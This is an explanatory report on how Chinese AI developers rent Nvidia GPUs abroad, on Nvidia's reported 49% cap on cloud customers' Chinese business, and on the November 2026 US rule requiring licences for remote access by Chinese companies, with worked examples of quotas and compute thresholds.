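# Effects of Nvidia's 49% cap on Chinese business: cloud operators and Chinese AI developers

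## Why do Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips outside China?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors on which developers train and run AI models. US export controls keep its best processors out of China, so Chinese AI companies rent them in other countries, above all in Southeast Asia, and use them over the internet. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described this quota six days after the Financial Times first reported it. On 19 November, a US rule took effect that requires licences for much of the same rental business. Before these restrictions, the business had grown over several years, and most of it was legal.

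### From Nvidia to the renter

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does thousands of simple calculations at once. That suits AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training or running it mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers. In training, the developer feeds the model text or images, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for trillions of words. One training job may use thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The GPUs need fast links because each must get results from the others before starting the next step.

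Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. One request needs only a few GPUs, and different requests can go to different buildings. A popular service may still use a lot of computing power in total, but it can run on weaker chips in different places, which a large training run cannot easily do. Many Chinese companies divide their work this way, training models in foreign data centres and serving users from domestic ones. People in the industry described this practice to the Chinese magazine Caijing as "train abroad, infer at home", in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

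Several firms stand between Nvidia and the developer. A server maker builds the chips into servers, usually eight to a machine for the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced data-centre GPUs. A GPU rental firm, or "neocloud", buys the servers and sells time on them. The data-centre owner provides the building, power and cooling, and often has nothing to do with the servers inside. Leasing space to tenants who have their own machines is called colocation, and it is the normal arrangement in Southeast Asia. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) puts it at 84% of the region's data centres. In the United States, companies that built their own facilities hold 48% of live capacity.

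The tenant in a colocation hall may be a GPU rental firm with Chinese customers or a Chinese internet company that has brought its own servers. The rental firm's customers only use its chips, whereas the internet company owns the chips it uses. This is the most important difference under US export law, although an engineer in Beijing would hardly notice it when submitting a training job.

Nscale, a British GPU rental firm, has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarised. Under one of these leases, Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat, is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia. (A GB300 combines B300 GPUs with a central processor that Nvidia also designed.)

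### Why Chinese companies cannot simply buy the best chips

Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has limited Chinese access to advanced chips that depend on US technology, according to Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026). Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits at the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly relied on a few thousand of one such chip, the H800, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Nvidia later made another, the H20, solely for the Chinese market, but the US tightened controls on that chip too in April 2025. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the top Chinese developers still worked mainly on Nvidia chips despite these controls.

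In January 2026, the US government began to consider applications to sell China the H200, which is older and less powerful than the B300 but much more powerful than the H20. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an account of South China Morning Post reporting by the Russian trade site ServerNews, lists three conditions: the exporter had to show that the sale would not disadvantage American buyers, the Chinese customer had to set up procedures for complying with the export rules, and the chips had to be available for independent testing in the United States.

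Very few H200 chips reached China. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that the first ones arrived in the quarter to 26 July and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue, which is less than $890 million. Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

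American conditions are only part of the reason. Beijing also discouraged the imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Beijing required data centres with state support to use only Chinese chips. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, described a drive to localise nearly the whole semiconductor industry. However, Tao wrote before the H200 licences existed, and a sales figure alone cannot separate Beijing's effect on the shortfall from Washington's. The Chinese alternatives are also weaker. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, rates Nvidia's leading chips as five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

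A chip in a Malaysian data centre never enters China, so its Chinese user doesn't need the US to license its export or Beijing to accept its import.

### Why renting was a different legal matter

US export law deals mainly with goods that move. When a rental firm in Malaysia lawfully buys and keeps Nvidia servers, a Chinese company can send it jobs over the internet without ever taking possession of a chip. According to an August 2026 Caijing article, renting remotely was not directly illegal, and existing rules gave the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) little basis for punishing it. The article listed three exceptions: a company on a US blacklist could not rent controlled capacity without permission, nobody could hide the real customer behind a shell company or false papers, and nobody could take the chips back to China.

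BIS could restrict whom foreign data centres serve by attaching conditions to the export licences for their chips. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the bureau had not historically used this authority, which it said likely meant that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. The same gap also let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States. Carnegie thought that they probably did so, but preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

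A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote use of a controlled chip like an export of that chip. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but industry groups and some foreign governments objected to such broad power over a cross-border service, according to Carnegie.

The guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned ownership, though people sometimes take it for a ban on renting. Since 17 November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, in any other country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section of the regulations that demanded licences worldwide. Four months later the Trump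 administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a law firm's note, traces this ambiguity to that decision not to enforce.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the text only clarified rules "in place since 2023". That is legally correct, but subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies in places like Malaysia may still have been buying Nvidia's best chips for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, which called the number unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*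 carried a claim of hundreds of thousands. If the claim is roughly right, Chinese companies may have owned a good part of the computing capacity they were said to rent in Southeast Asia, and rented only the data center space.

Under the guidance, data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing chips they already held "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering even chips that had arrived without a valid licence. After May 2026, a Chinese company could no longer count on buying new servers through a foreign subsidiary, but it could still rent the same servers from a non-Chinese owner, so the guidance, if anything, made renting more important.

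Renting chips overseas also drew attention. In July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. By 7 August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, Nvidia was also tightening its own checks and had cut the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half. GPU rental firms failed the first review especially often, the report said.

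### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

The most widely quoted figures come from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to Garcia Herrero's summary, the report estimates that capacity rented abroad makes up 23% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. She adds that about two-thirds of the overseas rental is in Southeast Asia, but does not give a source for that figure.

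Behind the percentages are counts in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022 that analysts use as a measuring unit, so that 1,000 chips with twice its power count as 2,000. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies reach through foreign cloud platforms. ServerNews gives the results:

| | 2026 | 2027 (projected) |
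|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AI computing power | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented abroad | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Rented share, from these rounded figures | about 22% | about 32% |

*中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the rented share for 2026 at about 24% and smuggled chips at another 22%. Rounding probably explains most of the difference between 22% and 24%. The institute expected China to add 4.2 million H100-equivalents in a year, with 1.8 million of them (43%) rented in other countries. That projection extended the trend from before the new US rule, so it is now more useful as an indication of what Chinese companies stood to lose than as a forecast.

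The estimate for 2026 is uncertain. The press accounts give single figures with no range, and two of the four inputs are things that the people involved have reason to hide. If smugglers had brought in half as many chips as the institute thinks, the rented share would rise only from about 22% to 24%. An error in the rented figure matters more, since 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million would make the share 29%. The institute also used the report to urge tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds, so a second count would be useful, though this is no reason to dismiss the first.

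In the best independent estimate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), Cassia King calculated that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, nearly twice the institute's total for all Chinese computing power, is best read as a ceiling, because it is based on what cloud companies would have left after US labs had taken their share. The institute's figure of 1 million is near the bottom of the range. King concluded that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true figure and that, as far as she knew, the companies do not share it with the US government either.

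*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any means, much as the institute did. A companion piece by Nick Corvino instead estimates capacity from demand, based on the computing power that training and serving China's models must require. This second method can catch capacity that left no trace in trade records, but it cannot show which country the chips are in, which is essential for measuring rented capacity abroad.

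Nvidia's accounts do not show who ends up using its equipment. The company billed about a fifth of its revenue in the financial year to January 2026 to Singapore, as Asia Times noted, but almost none of that equipment stays there, so the figure does not measure Chinese demand. Construction is a somewhat better sign that the rental business was growing fast. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, data centre capacity under contract rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research quoted by Caijing. Chinese tenants account for only some of that capacity.

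### Who the renters are

There is fairly good evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rent chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing people with direct knowledge of the deployments, reported that both were training their latest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot's account of the report, they had steadily moved training abroad since the US tightened controls on the H20 that April, and they leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators who owned and ran the equipment. Carnegie concluded, more cautiously, that the two "seem to have primarily relied" on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Alibaba's suppliers reportedly included Damac, an Emirati company. ByteDance is also among the customers in Nscale's $3 billion of leases.

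Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies have also been building their own data centres in Southeast Asia over the past two years, so they do not rent everything they use there.

Tencent's deals are the ones with known chip counts. Besides the 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, it can use 15,000 B200s, the B300's immediate predecessor, in Japan under a $1.2 billion deal that Carnegie describes. If each of these 21,000 chips counts as two or three H100s, together they equal 42,000 to 63,000 H100s. That is roughly 5% of the million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to renting, so most of that total can't be traced to deals of known size.

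The evidence on the model start-ups is thinner, and some of it comes from an opponent. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its model on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand to get round US export controls. In the same post he accused the company of copying an Anthropic model on a large scale. China's foreign ministry replied the next day, objecting in general terms to turning technology and trade into political weapons. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between major models if it loses access to foreign capacity, which supports at least the broad point that it depends on that capacity. Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has had trouble with its next release as overseas capacity has become harder to get, according to Reuters reporting cited by 정.

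Smaller labs also sought to rent chips abroad. On 12 November, nine days after the news of the 49% cap and a week before the US rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China, citing three people familiar with the matter. The reason given in AsiaOne's version of the report, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), was fear that a spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

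## What did Nvidia reportedly require of its cloud customers?

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, Nvidia's sales force and regional teams had passed the instruction on verbally, and the company had issued nothing in writing. The limit applied only to new contracts and was the first of its kind that Nvidia had set.

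The cap covered Nvidia's customers everywhere, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Most of them probably didn't have to change anything. A rental firm in Texas with a handful of Chinese customers is already far below 49%, so in practice the cap mattered to firms that had built their business on Chinese demand, many of them in Southeast Asia. The cap also couldn't directly bind data-centre owners who only lease out space, because they buy no GPUs. Nvidia could reach them only through their tenants.

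When the news agency AFP asked about the report, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, saying instead that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." ServerNews published a longer comment from an Nvidia spokesperson, who argued that American developers need data centres built on American chips to compete abroad, and that US policy encourages cloud services around the world to use them. Neither comment mentions a quota, and if anything, both are arguments for selling to more foreign clouds.

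In the first two weeks, the evidence for the cap came from five Financial Times sources, which is a good number for a story of this kind. The other articles of 3 November repeat the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it.

The exemption for existing agreements could apply either to a cloud company's chip purchases or to its leases to its own customers. Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, refers to existing leases. If that is right, some very large rentals were exempt. ServerNews lists an agreement for Tencent to rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, and another that gives ByteDance access to 36,000 chips from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. But an operator that signed a lease before November might still need to buy the chips for it, and it is unclear whether the exemption would cover that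 purchase.

### The earlier list of approved buyers

Before Nvidia limited whom its customers could serve, it had already restricted which Asian companies could buy from it. The Financial Times, citing three people, reported in July 2026 that Nvidia's list of approved Asian buyers left out more than half of its previous customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. These countries had come up most often in cases of chips diverted to China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* describes how Nvidia sent staff to customers' data centres, checked contracts and interviewed end users. Firms that failed could make changes and apply again, although Nvidia had not published its criteria.

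Washington had pressed for these checks. In March, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware into China through a Southeast Asian front company. Taiwanese authorities later raided Supermicro's offices in Taiwan. Huang told reporters in May, "We insist our partners are compliant."

In its July review, Nvidia was mainly trying to catch smugglers by checking whether each buyer was a genuine business or a shell company that would forward its servers to China. A rental firm in Johor with real servers and mostly Chinese tenants would not obviously have failed that test, but it would exceed the cap. GPU rental firms failed the review especially often, so Nvidia may already have been marking them down for having Chinese tenants. Still, the Financial Times's sources described the 51%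 requirement as new in November.

The list may have made renting more attractive. ServerNews reports that smuggling into China fell after Nvidia cut its Asian customers, and that this pushed Chinese technology companies to look for capacity in foreign clouds. Server prices in China also suggest this. In July a B300 server reportedly sold there for around $1 million, nearly double the US list price, according to The Next Web. By October the reported price was about $2.8 million, compared with $600,000 abroad. The July and October prices are only roughly comparable, because Sputnik describes the October equipment as a rack-scale system. Nvidia's list was also only one cause of the shortage, which Tom's Hardware attributes to a wider crackdown on smuggling by the United States and its allies.

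### Was the limit 49% or 50%?

Later reports put the limit at 50% and attribute it to Nvidia itself. The earliest, a German stock-market item of 17 November, *Nvidia stellt Chip-Verkauf an Kunden mit viel Vermietung an China offenbar ein* (2026), reports that Nvidia would no longer sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to China. It presents this as fresh bad news after Huang's resignation as chief executive (he returned within days). The Financial Times story was two weeks old by then, so Nvidia may have just said something new.

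On 26 November, CNBC mentioned the same limit while reporting that chip sellers had gone further and were refusing to supply rental firms with any Chinese customers. According to that report, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia "had said" it would not sell above the limit. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) also reports that Nvidia had stated the limit earlier, but calls it an internal threshold, which would be an odd term for a publicly announced limit. Neither report gives a date or an audience for the statement.

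Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, places the 50% limit before the US rule, but that doesn't settle the date. BIS announced the rule on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, so a statement first reported on the 17th could have come after the announcement but before the rule took effect. Faisal may also mean the cap that the Financial Times had already described. Nvidia held an earnings call on 17 November, but none of these accounts connects the limit with it.

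The 49% cap and the 50% limit are most likely the same policy, which Nvidia restated around the middle of the month or reporters rounded. Stan links the sentence about the 50% limit to the earlier article on the 49% cap, so at least one reporter took them for the same thing. The 50% version adds that the limit is measured in GPUs and that Nvidia stops selling to customers who exceed it. If Nvidia said this, it confirmed the substance of the cap about two weeks after declining to do so. It probably did, but this is not established because the speaker and occasion are unknown.

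### A share of what?

The term "services" doesn't specify what the cap measures, and press reports interpret it differently. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* treats the cap as a share of an operator's overall business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold. Reports of a 50% cap measure it in GPUs or computing capacity.

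The same firm can meet the 49% cap on one measure and exceed it on another. Suppose it rents 490 GPUs to Chinese companies and 510 to others, which is 49% by number of GPUs. If the Chinese customers pay 20% more per hour, they bring in about 54% of the revenue. If they run their GPUs around the clock and everyone else uses theirs half the time, they account for about 66% of the GPU hours used.

It matters even more whether the cap covers the whole firm or only each new order. Take a firm with 10,000 GPUs that rents 8,000 to Chinese companies and 2,000 to others. If the cap covers the whole firm, those 8,000 can be at most 49% of the total, so keeping them all means growing to 8,000 ÷ 0.49, or about 16,327 GPUs. The firm would have to buy 6,327 more and rent every one of them to non-Chinese customers, who would end up with more than four times as many as before. (With a 50% limit it would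 need 6,000 more, so the difference between the two reported figures is small.)

A firm that could not grow would have to move 3,100 GPUs from Chinese customers to others. If it could not find new non-Chinese customers, the number it could still rent to Chinese customers would depend on whether idle GPUs count towards the total. If only rented GPUs count, the firm could rent just 1,921 to Chinese customers alongside the 2,000 it rents to others, leaving 6,079 idle.

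Now suppose that the cap covers only new orders, and the firm buys another 1,000 GPUs. It can rent 490 of them to Chinese companies and must rent the other 510 to other customers. Its Chinese business grows, and the Chinese share of its total business falls only from 80% to 77%. That share would stay above 49% however many such orders the firm placed.

| | GPUs rented to Chinese companies | GPUs rented to others | Chinese share |
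|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Cap on whole firm, which grows to keep its Chinese customers | 8,000 | 8,327 | 49% |
| Cap on whole firm, which stays the same size | 4,900 | 5,100 | 49% |
| Cap on whole firm, which finds no new non-Chinese customers | 1,921 | 2,000 | 49% |
| Cap on a new order of 1,000 only | 8,490 | 2,510 | 77% |

The reports leave unclear whether the cap applies only to new orders or to all of a cloud firm's GPUs. Sparing existing agreements fits a cap on new orders better, because a firm that had to count all its GPUs might have to change its old leases. The 50% version fits a cap on the whole firm, because it covers the share of a customer's GPUs that Chinese companies rent, apparently including GPUs the customer already owns.

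Nvidia's definition of a Chinese company is unknown too. US export rules go by the headquarters of the ultimate parent, so they treat a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance as Chinese. If Nvidia instead went by where the company signing the lease is based, the same subsidiary would count as Singaporean. A Malaysian cloud company might also rent GPUs from a larger one and resell the time to a laboratory in Beijing. It would count as a non-Chinese customer unless someone checked who its own customers were.

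### How operators first reacted

The Financial Times quoted an unnamed group in Singapore. In Sputnik's version, the group expected cloud providers to have trouble complying because it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. It said the cap would certainly hurt business if Nvidia enforced it strictly. With too few non-Chinese customers available, a firm like the one in the example could not reach 49% by growing, and would find it difficult even to stay the same size.

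The group had an interest in making the cap look unworkable. Still, its remark was conditional on strict enforcement, which suggests that the group was not sure Nvidia would be that strict. The summary of Udinmwen's article omits that condition and describes foreign cloud providers as scrambling, but one group's remark is weak evidence for that.

None of these accounts names an operator that turned away a Chinese customer or cancelled an order because of the cap before 16 November. Chinese AI companies were still rushing to rent chips on 12 November, according to Reuters, which attributed the rush to the spy scandal around Huang. However, nine days is a short time for an effect to appear, especially since the cap spared existing contracts.

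### Why a spoken instruction could work

A cloud company that ignored the cap would apparently break no written term, and Nvidia would find it hard to sue. Nvidia would not need to sue, because it decides who gets the next chips. Demand still exceeds supply, as Faisal notes, so Nvidia's allocations determine which rental firms grow. If Nvidia refuses one buyer, it can sell the same chips to another and lose little, but the refused firm may already have leased a building, borrowed money and promised the capacity to customers.

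The force of this threat depends on the chip shortage. If Nvidia had unsold chips, it would lose a sale each time it refused a customer. The threat is also much weaker against a firm that already has the GPUs it wants and doesn't plan to order more.

Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to some rental firms, according to Faisal. These take effect only if the operator secures financing, deploys the infrastructure and wins Nvidia's approval. A firm that hopes for this support, as well as chips, has good reason to listen to what an Nvidia sales representative tells it.

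The Next Web argued in July that shutting out so many Asian customers would send business to suppliers with fewer compliance demands, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. However, a technology executive told the Financial Times, according to Tom's Hardware, that China's domestic suppliers were all sold out and that weaker chips would do if they were usable at all.

The cap's vagueness also helps Nvidia. Without a written rule to cite, a buyer can't prove that it has complied, and a cautious one will assume the strictest reading. Nvidia can still be lenient with customers it values. Asian firms were already in a similar position with the approved-buyer list, because they had to reapply without knowing the criteria.

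To enforce a 49% share, Nvidia has to know who uses the GPUs, but in July it had carried out inspections and interviews only in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. By the end of November, it was requiring rental firms to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocated any chips, according to Faisal's summary of a report in The Information, an American technology publication. These lists would make the limit much easier to enforce. However, the report came after the US rule had taken effect, and Faisal attributes the requirement to export controls, so it is not evidence that Nvidia was checking shares when it first announced the cap to its customers. In the first two weeks after that announcement, Nvidia probably had no way to check the figures that rental firms outside those three countries gave their sales representatives.

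## What did the US licensing rule add two weeks later?

On 16 November 2026, thirteen days after the news of the 49% cap, the US Commerce Department released a rule limiting how much computing power from advanced chips a foreign data centre can provide remotely to Chinese companies without a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register. It is US law, whereas Nvidia's cap was a spoken instruction about the Chinese share of a customer's business.

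The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), contains two independent controls. The data-centre control requires a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The five-country control requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. It exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

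Press reports often merge the two controls. The data-centre control covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from countries under a US arms embargo, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in those countries. Johnson also writes that chip sellers have 90 days to get their licences, when that period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies.

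### How the rule came about

The US government was working on the rule before anyone reported the cap. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described controls that officials might share with industry "as soon as September". Nvidia may therefore have known roughly what was coming when it set its cap, though there is no direct evidence that it set the cap for this reason.

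The last weeks of drafting coincided with a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips then left the country.

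Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Bonifacic (2026) noted in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that Nvidia had reinstated him by 26 November. His return did not reverse the policy. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that "the status quo is not coming back".

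The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed those restrictions to protect relations with China.

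The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Under an executive order, official government documents now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau's past practice may therefore be a poor guide to how strictly the government will judge licence applications.

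### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

Under the data-centre control, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, directly or indirectly, to Chinese companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. The control applies equally to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and Cuba.

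In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking who the customers are. Because the rule includes the word "indirectly," computing time that a Chinese company buys through a reseller also counts.

The rule can bind a Malaysian company with a Chinese customer because the United States claims authority over Nvidia's chips wherever they go. The chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but with US technology, which is the basis for the claim. US export law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which include a change of user or use within one country, so a company may need a licence even if the chips don't move.

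Suppose a Malaysian firm bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. If the banks leave in 2027 and a Chinese AI company takes over the capacity, the firm needs a licence first, even though the servers don't move. It needs one even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule removes the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little controlled US technology.

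The rule also counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. Unlinked sites apparently each get their own allowance, but clusters that small and separate would be of little use for a large training run.

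The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating capacity for Chinese customers from the rest. It also refers to Chinese "companies" in the plural when it explains the threshold, which suggests that an operator has to count its Chinese customers together. If each customer were counted separately, ten start-ups could each rent 700 H100s in the same building without anyone needing a licence.

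The control exempts two kinds of use. One is commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS exempted these because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to a company like ByteDance, which recommends videos to very many people. But its limits may be hard to enforce, because the same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data center operator may not be able to tell the difference.

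The rule also leaves out computing capacity inside the United States. It applies to chips "wherever located", but only when they are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that an American data centre buys and keeps. Nanos and colleagues still listed this as a gap in December, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

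BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could still approve a large Chinese lease. But operators and their lenders have to plan without knowing how often it will approve such leases.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

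The B300 reaches the threshold much sooner. Nvidia's specification for a server with eight B300s lists 108,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip, which gives 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed that depends on skipping zeros in the calculation, but that speed doesn't count under export law. Eight-bit operations would give only 36,000 TPP, but the highest result is the one that counts.

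| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

At the US list price of a little over half a million dollars per server, 28 B300 servers cost roughly $15 million, a small order in this business. Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia are at least 27 times the threshold, even if each counts as only one B300. Its 15,000 B200s in Japan, at 36,000 TPP each, are 45 times the threshold. Even the few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly relied on would be at least twice the threshold, since the H800 has the same TPP as the H100.

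BIS writes that it set the threshold at a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. Below it, a Chinese company could still do research, adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but it could not rent enough computing power in one place to train a model that competes with the best.

### Licences for shipments to five countries

The five-country control applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS picked these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might be sent on to China or another forbidden destination. This control matches what officials suspect in the Megaspeed case more closely than the data-centre control does.

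BIS's summary of this control gives no minimum quantity, so a Thai university that orders a single B300 server for its own researchers would apparently need a licence, even though it has no Chinese customers.

The main exclusion is for buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. These sales must be reported to the government. Stan's article suggests that the American buyers do this every month, but Morrison Foerster, the better authority on a point of law, puts the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exclusion favours American cloud companies over local ones. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one and wait.

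An American company is free only from the five-country control. If it provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies from that data centre in Johor, it would need a licence under the data-centre control like anyone else. This could matter to Oracle, which reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips to Tencent. New shipments for typical cases would fall under the two controls as follows:

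| Who receives the chips, and for whom | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian firm in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian firm in Malaysia, Chinese customers above the threshold | Licence | Licence |
| US firm in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but a report |
| US firm in Malaysia, Chinese customers above the threshold | Licence | No licence, but a report |
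| Japanese firm in Japan, Chinese customers above the threshold | Licence | No licence |
| Japanese firm in Japan, Chinese customers below the threshold | No licence | No licence |

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so moving a data centre from Malaysia to Vietnam, for example, might help only for a while. BIS also threatens governments with import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls if they tolerate evasion.

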